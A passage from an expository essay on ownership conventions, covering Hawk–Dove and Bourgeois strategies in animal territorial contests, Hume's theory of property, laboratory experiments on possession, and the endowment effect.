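A few studies have looked at the payoffs themselves. In 1988, Peter Hammerstein and Susan Riechert published an analysis of territorial contests in two local forms of the spider *Agelenopsis aperta*. Kokko and colleagues cite it as evidence that differences in payoffs correspond to differences in behaviour, which any version of the Hawk–Dove model requires. Payoffs can also depend on the number of rivals. *The Effect of Intruder Density on Territoriality and Dominance* reports that swimming crabs occupying territories spent longer on defence and ended up with smaller territories when researchers added more intruders.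 This supports the population models' assumption that a territory is worth less when more animals compete for it, but the experiment does not test whether that leads to respect for owners.

### Two reports of the reverse rule

Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which intruders systematically attack and residents retreat. One is *Oecobius civitas*, a social spider that J. W. Burgess described in *Scientific American* in 1976. The other is the goldeye, a freshwater fish that Fernet and Smith studied in captivity the same year.

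Neither case is secure. For the spider, Kokko and colleagues cite a 1998 article by Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams as a dissenting view. The goldeye were kept in a tank, so they could not leave to look for another territory, as the theory of anti-Bourgeois assumes they can. A resident might also retreat because the intruder is stronger. Showing that a population follows anti-Bourgeois would require testing the same animals in both roles to see whether they attack as intruders and give way as owners.

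The reverse rule, under which an owner leaves as soon as a rival arrives, would be hard to miss if it were common, because researchers have recorded so many territorial contests. Biologists could still have overlooked other cases, since an observer who hasn't marked the animals might think that the territory was never occupied for long.

### Mice that share a maze

Rules about who gets what can also develop within an animal's lifetime. Choe, Byun and colleagues (2017), in *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit*, put pairs of male mice in a maze with an arm on each side. The reward was mild electrical brain stimulation that mice seek to repeat. Each round started when both mice entered the central zone, and a light then came on at random in the left or right arm. The first mouse to reach the lit arm received five seconds of stimulation, but the stimulation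 stopped if the second mouse entered too.

Nineteen pairs of mice played up to 40 rounds a day for 20 days. At first, both mice ran for every light. Later, in many pairs, one mouse took the reward when the left arm lit up and the other took it when the right arm did, and each mostly stayed out of the other's arm. By the researchers' criterion, 23 of the 38 mice followed this rule more often than expected by chance. Pairs in which both mice followed it eventually played 2.26 rounds a minute, compared with 1.39 for pairs in which neither did, and they divided the reward almost equally.

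This is close to the correlated equilibrium described earlier, with the random light in place of the coin. It is also arbitrary, as a convention is, since it doesn't matter which mouse gets which side. Choe and colleagues then paired mice that had both learned to take the same side. At least one mouse in each new pair had to give up its old side, yet these pairs developed the rule faster than the original pairs had, so the mice had apparently learned more than a habit of turning left or right.

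Choe and colleagues conclude in one place that the mice adopted a Bourgeois strategy, but elsewhere say only that the behaviour may correspond to one. The resemblance is loose, because the mice divided the maze by side rather than by who arrived first. The mice also gave up little by holding back. A mouse gained nothing by entering an occupied arm, because the stimulation stopped, so it gave up a possible reward only when it let its partner reach the lit arm first. In a control experiment, a second mouse's arrival no longer ended the stimulation, and nearly every round finished with both mice in the same arm.

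The researchers also tested five pairs of hungry mice with food pellets as the reward. Aggression occurred in 57% of those sessions, compared with 8% of the sessions with brain stimulation, and dominant mice took more than their share. The two versions differed in several ways, so hunger may not fully explain the difference. Still, the contrast fits Grafen's view that conventions settle contests only when the outcome is not very important.

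### Encounters that never become fights

Most field studies record who wins fights, but respecting ownership means not starting them. Kokko and colleagues cite as an example Turner's 1994 study of fighting tactics in the cichlid fish *Oreochromis mossambicus*. Turner excluded every case in which the intruder retreated without a fight, which was reasonable in a study of tactics, but those cases made up 95% of the total.

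Counting only fights can make an ownership rule look weaker than it is. Suppose that 100 intruders approach territory owners, 95 retreat at once, and the owners win three of the five fights that follow. The owners win only 60% of the fights but keep their territories in 98 of the 100 encounters.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that intruders respect ownership when owners win because they are stronger. Counting retreats does not fully solve this problem, because some of the animals that flee may only have been passing through.

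Researchers therefore need to know how many of the intruders that wanted the territory challenged for it, as well as who won. Kokko and colleagues apply this to the speckled wood butterfly. In Kemp and Wiklund's experiments, contests always began immediately, which suggests that intruders did not respect ownership and that residents won by being more aggressive. This corresponds to the outcome of the population model in which everyone fights, combined with differences in ability. Davies's intruders, which left within seconds, may have belonged to a population with a different outcome, because vacant sunspots were common. Davies has said that he would like someone to film the butterflies in a summer when sunspots are scarce to see whether the contests change.

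### Ability, motivation or convention

The experiments with great tits and caged butterflies and the work on burrows support Leimar and McNamara's view that owners succeed because of ability and motivation. Davies has come to a similar view. He told Sridhar that he had been too quick to accept an arbitrary rule, and that he doesn't think anyone now considers such rules important.

Kokko and colleagues accept that owners and intruders nearly always differ in some way, but argue that a convention is still possible. In their model, respect for owners would evolve even without differences in strength, which only reinforce it. They also point out that the prior-residence effect appears in very different animals, whatever the resource or the weapons, and consider it too consistent to be explained by whichever difference happens to be present in each case.

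Evidence from butterflies partly supports this argument. In the studies that Takeuchi reviews, owners are larger than intruders in seven species, smaller in one and about the same size in several others. They are older in two species and younger in two. Owners tend to win in all of these species, even though the traits associated with ownership vary. However, different kinds of contest may depend on different abilities, and a researcher who measures enough traits will probably find one that differs between owners and intruders by chance.

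In almost any species, holding a place tends to give an animal information about it, and often warmth or a better position, so owners could win nearly everywhere without any convention. Kokko and colleagues' claim is hard to refute with the usual evidence, because they expect a convention and differences in strength to occur together. Among the field and laboratory studies described here, Davies's second experiment comes closest to showing a pure rule of ownership, but nobody has shown that his newcomers had no other advantage.

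A better test would be to take two animals of equal strength and experience, give one possession at random, and count how often the other challenges it. Even that would show only how the animals behave now. Kokko and colleagues suggest comparing related species on an evolutionary tree to find out whether respect for owners came before or after the differences in strength.

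## Hume's account of property as a convention

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that property began as a convention, and that people can respect possession without anyone to enforce it. Economists and philosophers have since restated his argument as a game, often with the Bourgeois strategy at its centre.

Hume was answering the English philosopher John Locke, who thought that people come to own a thing by mixing their labour with it, whether or not anyone else agrees. Jeremy Bentham later argued, by contrast, that there is no property without law. For Hume, property is older than law but depends on how other people behave, so nobody can create it alone. In *Property as Emergent Order*, the legal scholar Michael Crawford (2022) prefers Hume to Locke because Locke's argument cannot persuade people who reject its moral premise, that each person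 owns himself, while Hume's relies only on self-interest.

### Why people leave each other's goods alone

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume distinguishes three kinds of goods. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind. An attacker can ruin someone's health or strength but gains nothing by it. Possessions are the only goods that a thief can take and use as well as the owner could, and they are always scarce. Property would be pointless if everything were as plentiful as air, or if people cared about strangers as much as about themselves. These conditions of scarcity and limited generosity are close to those of the Hawk–Dove game.

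According to Hume, self-interest can lead people to leave each other's goods alone, but generosity doesn't, because people favour their families and friends, whose interests clash with those of other families. People who keep seizing each other's goods can't count on keeping anything, so each of them gains if everyone abstains, and each abstains on condition that the others do. Hume compares them to two men rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised each other anything. He thinks languages and money began the same way.

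The rule takes hold gradually, as people suffer from breaches and come to expect restraint from each other. Hume regarded the state of nature as a fiction and thought the rule so simple that any parent must impose it to keep the peace among children.

People benefit from the whole system of restraint, but not from every act of following the rule. If a good man returns a fortune to a miser, the public loses by it, and the good man may lose too. Hume argues that the words "property", "right" and "obligation" mean nothing until people have such a system, so nobody can use a right of property to explain how the system began.

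### Hume's rules for who gets what

A rule that possession must be stable is no use until people know who is to have what. The obvious answer is to give each thing to the person it suits best, but one thing may suit several people, and each would judge in his own favour. Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property*, therefore proposes five general rules:

| Rule | Who gets the thing | Hume's reason or example |
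|---|---|---|
| Present possession | Whoever holds it when society begins | People grow attached to what they are used to, so they readily agree |
| Occupation | The first person to possess it | Leaving it without an owner would invite violence |
| Prescription | Whoever has held it for a long time | Nobody can trace the first possessor any more |
| Accession | The owner of something closely connected to it | The fruit of a garden, the young of cattle |
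| Succession | The dead owner's children | The parent would presumably have wanted it, and people work harder for their heirs |

Present possession works only at the beginning. In an established society it would reward every successful theft, so the other four rules take over.

Hume suspects that the imagination, more than public benefit, fixes most of these rules. When two things already seem connected, the mind tends to add a further connection, so people readily assign a thing to the person who already holds it. In his example, a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrel over a bottle of Rhenish, one of burgundy and one of port, and an umpire would naturally give each man his own country's wine (Hume treats port as Spanish). But he admits that such causes are hard to separate, and he leaves readers to choose between imagination and public benefit. He is more definite about accession,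 which he attributes to the imagination alone.

It is often unclear to the imagination who owns something. A hunter who has run a hare to exhaustion would feel wronged if a stranger rushed in and seized it, but a man reaching for an apple has no complaint if somebody quicker picks it. Hume retells an old story in which two Greek colonies each send a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower runner throws his spear into the gate before the other arrives, and Hume thinks nobody can settle which colony owns the city.

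Courts have to settle such disputes anyway. In *Ownership and trade from evolutionary games*, Yee (2003) recounts *Pierson v. Post*, a nineteenth-century American case in which Post was hunting a fox when another man killed it and carried it off. Post lost because the court held that possession requires a clear act that puts others on notice.

### Property as an equilibrium

The American philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's remarks into a definition in *Convention* (1969). A pattern is a convention in his sense only if people know that they all expect each other to follow it. Lewis also required that nobody would have been better off if any one person, himself or someone else, had acted differently.

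Rowing meets this last requirement, since both men suffer if either stops pulling. Respect for owners does not meet it, because an intruder who retreats would prefer the owner to back down as well. With V = 2 and C = 4, the intruder gets nothing by retreating, but would have got 1 if the owner had played Dove too. Hume's comparison therefore understates the conflict of interest in property.

In the chapter *Property* of *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (2005, first published in 1986), the economist Robert Sugden asks whether Hume could be right that rules of property are self-enforcing among self-interested people, without law. Sugden defines a convention as any stable equilibrium of a game that has more than one, so Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois both qualify. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), treats such conventions as correlated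 equilibria, with the roles of owner and intruder as the signal.

Players can follow that signal without the sense of common interest that Hume thought necessary. Krier (2008), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, distinguishes cooperation, in which people work together towards a shared purpose, from convergence, in which they arrive at the same result without one. Bourgeois players only converge in this sense, whereas Hume's rowers cooperate.

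### Why possession and not some other cue

In theory, height or a coin toss could also decide who gives way. To explain why people use possession, Sugden borrows an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had not agreed on a place. Many chose Grand Central Station, whose only advantage was that it stood out to people who knew the city. Game theorists call this property salience or prominence.

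Sugden thinks that prominence comes largely from shared experience, so conventions spread by analogy. In a passage that Collins (2013) quotes in *Spontaneous order*, Sugden describes a bridge on his way to work that is too narrow for two cars to pass. When he first came to it, he expected the driver closer to it to have right of way, by analogy with "first come, first served", and he was right.

On this view, the convention that wins is the one that spreads fastest where none exists. Suppose that 10% of a population follow possession, 1% follow a rule under which the taller person plays Hawk, and everyone else plays Hawk half the time. Suppose also that V = 2, C = 4, and height is unrelated to possession. People who follow a rule then earn an extra 0.5 in each contest with someone who follows the same rule, and nothing extra in other contests. Followers of possession therefore gain an extra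 0.05 per contest on average, and followers of height 0.005. Possession initially spreads ten times as fast, and its lead grows.

It is also fairly clear who possesses a thing, despite Hume's hard cases. If a rule gave the thing to the needier person, both contestants might believe they were needier and fight over it. Hume rejected suitability as a rule for much the same reason.

Another advantage of a rule based on possession is that things stay with the people who hold them. If taller people always took precedence, a field would change hands whenever somebody taller came along, and nobody would know what they could safely keep. The same would happen under anti-Bourgeois, where the possessor gives way to the newcomer, so Hume's argument from the benefits of stability gives people a reason to prefer Bourgeois.

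When nobody possesses a thing, people look for another connection between it and a claimant. Sugden (2005), in *Possession*, begins with the oil and gas under the North Sea, which several states could claim and most of them could have fought over. They mostly divided the seabed along median lines, giving each part to the nearest country, much as Hume's rule of accession would suggest. Experiments such as the one in *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) test whether people favour possession over other cues.

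### What the Bourgeois strategy leaves out

The Bourgeois result supports Hume's central claim that a rule of possession can persist among self-interested people without promises or law, although some researchers think that network simulations undermine his account of how it began. But the reasons for restraint differ. Hume's people leave others' goods alone so that others will leave theirs alone, whereas a Bourgeois intruder retreats because the owner would fight, regardless of what happens to its own possessions. Hume's reason works only if people meet again or hear about each other, so a repeated game would fit it better.

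The alternatives to respecting possession also differ. In *A Defense of Humean Property Theory*, the legal philosopher Ira Lindsay (2021) describes a free-for-all that is itself stable because nobody gains by being the first to hold back, whereas universal fighting in Hawk–Dove is unstable when C exceeds V.

The Bourgeois rule also protects whoever is in possession now, even a thief against the person robbed. In Nick Davies's experiment, a butterfly that had settled in an empty sunspot beat the male that had previously held it. Hume accepted such a rule only when society first forms, because afterwards it would prevent the return of stolen goods.

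Respect for ownership is harder to explain when the owner is absent. Crawford gives the example of a woman who leaves her coat on a cinema seat while she visits the snack bar. Others leave the seat free, although she has no legal right to it and isn't there to defend it. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, describes a fishing village in Yorkshire where the first person on a stretch of shore after high tide could gather driftwood into piles. He marked each pile as his by placing two stones on top, and he lost his claim if he had not removed the wood after two more high tides.

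In the basic game, people have no reason to leave unattended wood alone, since there is nobody to fight. Even if the owner might return, a thief who hands the wood back when caught loses nothing by trying. Something else has to deter theft, such as later retaliation, a bad reputation or the anger of other villagers.

Lindsay suggests that neighbours who at first only avoid fights might come to expect restraint from each other and start leaving things unguarded now and then. If nothing goes missing, others might copy them. This is plausible among neighbours, who can stop trusting each other after a theft, but much less so among strangers who meet once.

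In *Of the transference of property by consent*, Hume points out that possession depends heavily on chance, so things often end up with people who have little use for them. His remedy is to let owners give them away or exchange them. The Bourgeois strategy fits the sale of a coat, because a Bourgeois population will respect the buyer as the new possessor once the seller hands it over. It fits less well with Hume's example of a seller who hands over the keys of a granary in place of the corn, because the buyer then owns grain he has never held. Loans are even harder to fit in, because a borrower who followed the Bourgeois rule would fight the lender to keep what he had borrowed.

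Yee extends the game to include trade and claims that, once people respect possession, owners who trade do better than owners who don't. That would give people a motive to adopt Hume's remedy, but it does not explain why they came to respect possession. Yee finds that respect for possession is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, but the model does not include the reverse rule.

Enforcement by third parties is missing as well. Later in the *Treatise*, Hume brings in magistrates because a small gain now tempts people more than the distant benefits of order. Lindsay argues that enforcement and voluntary respect support each other. No government could police constant theft, but when most people comply it can catch the few who don't.

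In *Evolutionary Theory and the Origin of Property Rights*, Krier (2009) concludes that game theory can explain a basic system of rights rooted in possession but not complex property systems. He turns instead to an approach that goes back to the economist Harold Demsetz, who held that property rights develop when their benefits come to outweigh their costs, to explain the complex systems.

### Whether a convention can create a right

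The Bourgeois strategy explains why people avoid a fight, but it doesn't explain rights. Someone who backs away from a guard dog also avoids a fight, without thinking that the dog has a right to the yard. A right means that others ought to leave a thing alone even when they could safely take it.

In Hume's account, people first establish the rule of property out of self-interest and later come to approve of it morally. In a large society, people often lose sight of their own interest in general order, but they still notice when somebody wrongs them, and they sympathise with victims they have never met. They then judge their own conduct by the same standard. Upbringing and concern for reputation strengthen this moral feeling.

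Sugden similarly argues that people come to resent those who break a convention at their expense. With the usual payoffs, a Bourgeois player averages 1 against another Bourgeois player, −0.5 against a Hawk and 1.5 against a Dove. This suggests that people who follow the convention have reason to resent those who fight for what others hold, but not those who give up their own possessions without a fight.

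Hume's account explains why people believe in property rights, but it is less clear that it justifies them. Lindsay argues that Humean conventions do ground genuine moral rights. Hume thought that property is a product of human sentiment and nothing real in the objects, so he would not have looked for a deeper justification. A follower of Locke has some reason to be dissatisfied, since people could come to approve of an unjust convention in the same way.

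Lindsay accepts that the convention ratifies whatever people hold when it begins, even if their holdings are unequal or were unfairly acquired. Hume claimed that every individual still gains from the convention. Crawford, citing Sugden, doubts this, because some people might have done better without it.

The game supports the doubt. A woman who is the owner in only one contest in ten averages 0.2 under the Bourgeois rule, compared with 0.5 in the old mixture of Hawk and Dove. Yet she can't do better by breaking the rule on her own, because she would average −0.7 if she always fought. Yee finds that respect for possession remains stable however rarely people are owners, as long as they sometimes are. This stability has a limit, because Grafen's desperadoes have so little to lose that they fight anyway.

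Hume could reply that the right comparison is with the collapse of society, which would leave even the poorest worse off. Lindsay makes the more modest argument that people who disagree about fairness can still cooperate if they presume that existing holdings are valid, and thinks this leaves room for liberal as well as conservative policies. This is a good argument for not reopening every claim at once, but it would apply equally well to any other distribution.

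A different weakness of salience is that, if it comes from shared experience, it can select a rule only among people who share enough of that experience. Sugden's expectation at the bridge would have been wrong if the other driver had been used to giving way to the larger vehicle. Sugden's theory partly answers this, since only a few people need to share an idea at first for it to spread. But that helps only within a group whose members already deal with each other. If two communities had settled on different rules, each would find its own rule obvious when they met.

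Another reply, based on Hume's psychology, is that possession should stand out to almost anyone, whatever their customs, if people everywhere grow attached to what they have long held. The explanation would then depend on a common human disposition that is not part of the game.

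## Laboratory experiments with people

An experimenter can test the ownership rule by giving possession at random to one of two equal contestants, which is hard to do with butterflies but easy with people. Economists had run Hawk–Dove games in the laboratory for years before anyone seems to have tried this. In most earlier experiments, players differed only in a neutral label or in whom they faced.

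### Separation without possession

In theory, mixing is unstable when one group of players faces another. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) reports this instability among students who didn't know they were in separate groups. The experiment had eight sessions at the University of California, Santa Cruz, seven with 12 players and one with ten. A Hawk earned 0 against another Hawk and 15 against a Dove, while a Dove earned 3 against a Hawk and 9 against another Dove. These are the usual payoffs with V = 12 and C = 18, with 3 added to each. Each period lasted two minutes, and players could switch between the two actions as often as they liked while their earnings accumulated.

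In ten of the 20 periods, each player faced everyone else at once. In the other ten, the software divided the players into two fixed halves, and each player faced only the other half. The instructions described both arrangements, but players never learned which was in use, and all of them saw the same kind of screen.

When everyone faced everyone, the share playing Hawk settled near two thirds, which is V/C. When the software divided the players into two halves, one half played Hawk more often and the other less. By the end of a period, the estimated gap between the halves in the share playing Hawk was 60 percentage points. In the undivided periods it was 23 points, about what chance would produce. Total earnings were 77% of the maximum in the divided periods and 55% in the undivided ones, but earnings were much less equal in the divided periods. If one half had always played Hawk and the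 other always Dove, every player in the first would have earned 15 and every player in the second 3.

This is the saddle point from Selten's theorem, and the payoffs show why the halves moved apart. If one of six opponents plays Hawk, a player earns 12.5 from Hawk and 8 from Dove. If five of the six play Hawk, the player earns 2.5 from Hawk and 4 from Dove. The incentive to conform is therefore three times as large in the hawkish half (4.5 against 1.5), and Oprea and colleagues suggest that this is why that half came closer to complete separation.

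Chance had some influence on which half won. The software gave every player a random starting action in each period. When these actions favoured the half that had won the previous period, that half won again about 90% of the time. When they clearly favoured the other half, the two halves won about equally often.

A lopsided outcome can therefore arise among people who see no roles and do not know they are following a rule. But each player in this experiment stayed in the same half throughout, like buyers and sellers in a market, whereas the Bourgeois strategy requires the same person to fight as owner and retreat as intruder. The two halves also separated only after many adjustments. Oprea and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by their co-author Daniel Friedman, in which groups played 10 to 16 separate rounds and two-group play came within one player of a pure outcome in only 14% of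 cases.

### Possession by gift, search or work

*Possession is nine tenths of the law*, by Marco Fabbri, Matteo Rizzolli and Antonello Maruotti, reports what they believe was the first Hawk–Dove experiment with adults to include possession. The 474 participants, mostly students at LUISS University in Rome, played in groups of six. In each of 30 rounds, software randomly paired the members of each group, and each pair contested 50 tokens, worth one euro. Two Hawks lost 25 tokens each on average. A Hawk facing a Dove took all 50, and two Doves got 15 each, because sharing reduced each player's half by 10.

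Without a convention, players should choose Hawk with probability 7/12. They would then average 6.25 tokens a round (the paper gives 7.5), compared with 25 if one player in every pair chose Hawk and the other gave way. With random play, about 24% of pairs would match the Bourgeois pattern by chance and another 24% would match the reverse, so coordination has to exceed these figures to count as evidence of a rule.

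The five versions of the experiment differed in how the players in a pair acquired their roles:

- **Labor:** both players spent a minute moving sliders on a screen to a set position, and whoever placed more of them correctly received the tokens.
- **Treasure Trove:** both searched the same 25 squares for a hidden code, and the first to register it received the tokens.
- **Master Red:** the pair did the same search, but the winner received only a colour and nobody held the tokens before the contest.
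- **Gift:** the computer gave the tokens to one of the two at random.
- **Lucky Red:** the computer assigned the colours red and blue at random, and again nobody held the tokens.

The instructions labelled the actions A and B and never mentioned possession, property or owners. After each round, players saw what their opponent had done, how often their group had played Hawk, and how much each type of player had earned on average.

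The rates below are approximate values for a typical participant, calculated from the paper's regression estimates. The last two columns also assume that the two players in a pair chose independently. "Possessor" means the winner of the search in Master Red, and whichever colour had won more of the coordinated contests in the first ten rounds in Lucky Red.

| Version | Possessors playing Hawk | Intruders playing Hawk | Pairs in the Bourgeois pattern | Pairs in the reverse pattern |
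|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 73% | 32% | 50% | 9% |
| Treasure Trove | 67% | 42% | 39% | 14% |
| Master Red | 61% | 31% | 42% | 12% |
| Gift | 57% | 36% | 37% | 15% |
| Lucky Red | 54% | 52% | 26% | 24% |

Possession favoured Bourgeois over the reverse rule in all three versions that used it. According to the abstract, possession "induces only bourgeois coordination (never antibourgeois)". This refers to the convention that prevailed; individual pairs did sometimes follow the reverse pattern. The result is striking because the payoffs were identical for both roles. Possessors had no advantage in a fight, a change of possession cost nothing, and nobody could mistake their role. Biologists' explanations for why owners win therefore don't apply, unless people value what they hold more highly (the endowment effect).

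Random colours, by contrast, produced almost no coordination. A clear pattern emerged in only one of the 15 Lucky Red groups, even though the researchers' labelling of the "possessor" made a convention easier to find. In theory, any visible difference between the players should be enough to establish a convention. The players may have needed more than 30 rounds. Players' colours could also change from round to round, so they had to learn a different response for each colour, whereas the players in California only had to settle on one action. Sugden's idea that people choose cues by analogy with familiar rules would explain why possession worked faster.

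Merit seems to have mattered at least as much as possession. Winning a colour in Master Red led to significantly more Bourgeois play than receiving the tokens by chance in Gift, and about as much as winning the tokens in Treasure Trove. Gift is the purest test of possession, and the effect there was modest. Possessors in Gift defended hardly more often than players with the favoured colour in Lucky Red, but intruders attacked much less, so possession alone apparently worked mainly by making people more willing to leave a thing to someone else.

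*Possession is nine tenths of the law* interprets the high rate of defence in Labor as support for Locke, who traced property to work. The design does not fully support this interpretation, because the loser of each round had also spent a minute moving sliders. Labor rewarded the better worker, so it tested success in a competition as much as work. Possessors defended more often in Labor than in Treasure Trove, but the difference was only marginally significant, and only after the researchers controlled for personal characteristics. Men defended more often than women across the experiment, but did not attack possessors significantly more often.

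Even in Labor, players often failed to coordinate. By the same rough calculation, both players fought in 23% of pairs, compared with 28% in Lucky Red. The rule had a larger effect on who won than on the amount of fighting.

The abstract of *Being Bourgeois. the Emergence of Private Property in the Lab* reports similar results. The paper appears to be an earlier version of the same study, with 30 periods and four of the five versions of the game under other names: Manna for Gift, Treasure for Treasure Trove, Effort for Labor and No Property for Lucky Red. According to the abstract, most participants coordinated on Bourgeois in the three versions with possession. Efficiency was similar in all four, but possession greatly reduced inequality between participants. One possible reason for the lower inequality is that players who take turns as possessor earn similar amounts under a Bourgeois rule,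 whereas without a rule bold players can keep profiting from timid ones.

### Foraging and theft in virtual worlds

In DeScioli and Wilson's *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* (2011), players gained possession through their own movements, whereas in the Rome contests the software assigned the tokens beforehand. Participants controlled avatars that gathered electronic food, which the researchers exchanged for cash, and the avatars could fight over the food. It was spread evenly in one condition and lay in patches in the other.

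When food was patchy, the avatar that arrived first was more likely to win. When food was evenly spread, arriving first gave no such advantage and costly fights were rare. This fits the theory, because a player who can find equally good food a few steps away has little reason to fight or need for a rule that prevents fights. A patch is also easier to claim by arriving first than thinly scattered food is.

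DeScioli and Wilson call the pattern an ownership convention, but as in animal studies, winning rates alone don't show whether newcomers held back or residents fought harder.

Theft can also occur without a fight. In *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*, Wilson (2015) describes an experiment he published with Erik Kimbrough and Vernon Smith in 2010. Eight people each produced two fictitious goods, red and blue. In an earlier experiment on the same platform, players had to discover that they could trade and that specialising would then make them richer. The software protected everything they produced. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson removed that protection to see whether the players would establish property themselves.

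This is closer to the theft game, in which challengers take or respect, than to Hawk–Dove. Unlike in either game, players can also talk. Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (2023) reproduces a conversation from an experiment with the same two colours of goods. One player proposes that each make one colour and split the output, calling this "the right way". The other replies that they had been doing that until the first player "started stealing".

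Anyone who calls an act "stealing" already assumes the rule that the experiment was supposed to let people create. Wilson argues that property arises from a shared, unspoken sense of proper conduct, and that people put a rule into words only when somebody breaks it. He compares this to polite conversation, where few people could list the rules but everyone recognises a bore. He bases his argument on a maxim of the Roman jurist Julius Paulus, that what is right does not come from the rule, but the rule comes from our knowledge of what is right.

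Hume put these steps in the opposite order, with self-interest before moral approval. Conversations between adults can't show which account of the origin of property is right, because adults already have the moral vocabulary. But they suggest that people faced with an unfamiliar form of property appeal to right and wrong well before any convention has had time to become established.

### Possessions that people give away

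Participants in Rome took home the cash they won. Hartley (2019), in *The continuing evolution of ownership*, objects to treating this kind of possession as the basis of human ownership, because people seldom keep what they take from nature. They usually pass it to their community, to someone in command or to the holder of a legal title.

Hartley's evidence is a mathematical model with three strategies. Resisters obtain an item from the environment and fight to keep it, Transferrers obtain one but surrender it on demand, and Demanders take items from others. The item is worth v, and obtaining it reduces a player's payoff by c. A fight reduces each side's payoff by f, and Demanders win a share P of fights. Hartley predicts that first possession will survive as long as f + c is less than (1 − P)v.

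Suppose v is 10, c is 2 and each side wins half of all fights. First possession then survives if f is 1 but not if f is 4. In Hawk–Dove, by contrast, more damaging fights make the Bourgeois rule safer. The models differ because Hartley's condition concerns whether resisting is worthwhile when Demanders are common. If f is 4 and everyone is a Resister, a lone Demander earns 1 while the Resisters earn 8, so Demanders can't spread.

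But while nobody demands anything, Transferrers earn the same as Resisters, so they can become more common by chance. With these numbers, Demanders can spread once Transferrers make up more than 78% of the population. In the theft game, peaceful owners can undermine respect for possession in the same way.

Hartley's objection limits what the experimental results explain but doesn't cast doubt on the results themselves. The results concern whether others will leave a thing with the person who holds it, while much of human property consists of rules about who must hand what to whom. Hartley gives the example of the !Kung of the Kalahari, among whom the owner of the arrow that first hit the animal distributes the meat. Hunters regularly exchange arrows, so the owner often didn't take the shot and may not have been there.

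### Norms that participants bring with them

Participants in these experiments have lived with property all their lives. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* presents the laboratory as a way to remove the influence of law and social norms, but concedes in its conclusion that students may have been brought up to respect possession. Anonymous play removes the legal consequences of taking something, but not the habit of leaving other people's things alone. Neutral wording doesn't remove that habit either if players can see that somebody has just earned the tokens.

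Because participants were randomly assigned, those in each version presumably arrived with similar habits, so the differences in results came from the versions themselves. But a version may have worked by reminding people of a rule they already knew. This would explain the order of the results rather well, since most people have learned that those who earn something should keep it, fewer would feel strongly about a computer's random gift, and nobody has learned that red takes precedence over blue.

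There is also evidence that people hold back when they have nothing to fear. The researchers cite experiments in which one player can take money from another who can't respond, and many players still respect the other's property to some extent. A Bourgeois intruder would take the money, because it retreats only from an owner who might fight. Some of the restraint in the Hawk–Dove experiment may therefore have had little to do with the risk of a fight.

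In 2008, the psychologists Ori Friedman and Karen Neary reported that young children infer who owns an object from who possessed it first. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* cites other studies in which young children fight hard to keep what they have and recognise other people's possessions. It interprets some of this work as suggesting that respect for property is partly innate.

Young children's judgments about who owns a toy are limited evidence for an innate tendency to play Bourgeois. Judging that a toy belongs to the child who had it first is different from leaving it alone, which is the behavior that corresponds to playing Dove. Many young children have also heard adults settle quarrels over toys, even if they know nothing of property law. Hume thought that parents have to teach children to respect possession to keep the peace. A tendency that appears early may be innate, or children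 may learn it early because every household needs it.

Comparisons between societies would help more, especially with people whose rules don't favour the possessor. The students in Rome and California probably had similar ideas about property. A !Kung hunter, who is used to the arrow's owner distributing the meat, might respond differently to a treasure hunt, or might treat it as a new situation and quickly settle on respecting possession. If people in many societies with different customs did the latter, local norms would be a less likely explanation for the convention.

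Changing the payoffs could show whether the same students retreat out of fear of losing a fight or out of habit. The prize could stay at 50 tokens while the cost of losing a fight falls from 100 tokens to 40. An intruder who is certain that the possessor will fight would then earn 5 tokens on average by fighting and nothing by retreating, so a player who cares only about tokens should attack. Anyone who still retreats must have a reason other than the Bourgeois calculation.

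Experimenters could also start a group on the reverse rule. Computer players could attack as intruders and yield as possessors for the first 20 rounds, until the human players had learned to do the same. People could then replace the computer players. If respecting possession is only one of several possible conventions, the reverse rule should persist. If the players soon went back to respecting possessors, they would be drawing on a preference or norm that isn't part of the payoffs.

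## The endowment effect as a psychology of ownership

The endowment effect is the tendency to demand more to give up an object than one would pay to acquire it. The economist Richard Thaler named it in 1980. The effect could favour possessors, because owners who value a thing more once they hold it have more to fight for than intruders, even when chance decided who the owner would be. Several theorists think that evolution produced the effect for this or a related reason.

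### Mugs and tokens

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave a coffee mug to every second student in a class of 44 at Cornell University. The mugs sold for $6 at the campus bookstore. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students the prices at which they would buy. Because seating alone decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. The students traded four in the first market and one or two in each of the next three. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay $2.75 at first and $2.25 later.

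The students knew how to trade, because they had just traded tokens that the experimenters exchanged for fixed sums of money. Across three token markets they made 33 trades, as theory predicted. They also weren't bluffing to influence the price, because the gap was just as large in a later experiment that drew the price at random, where sellers wanted $5.75 and buyers offered $2.25.

Franciosi and colleagues (1996) object that the random-price experiment did not control for wealth, since a student who receives a mug is slightly richer than one who doesn't. Another of the 1990 experiments controlled for wealth by adding a third group, the choosers, who did not own a mug but could pick either a mug or cash at each price. Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since both would go home with a mug or with money. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and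 the median buyer at $2.87. Nearly all of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from reluctance to part with the mug, and very little from reluctance to spend money.

Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They expect no such reluctance in people who hold goods only to resell them. They also had the impression from informal pilot studies that the effect was more consistent when people were handed an object than when they were promised one for later.

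Knetsch had found the same reluctance in 1989 without using money. Given a choice between a mug and a Swiss chocolate bar, 56% of students took the mug. Among students who had been given a mug first, 89% kept it, and among those who had been given the chocolate first, only 10% swapped it for a mug. Later researchers adapted this exchange for apes and for people who rarely use money.

### From attachment to fighting

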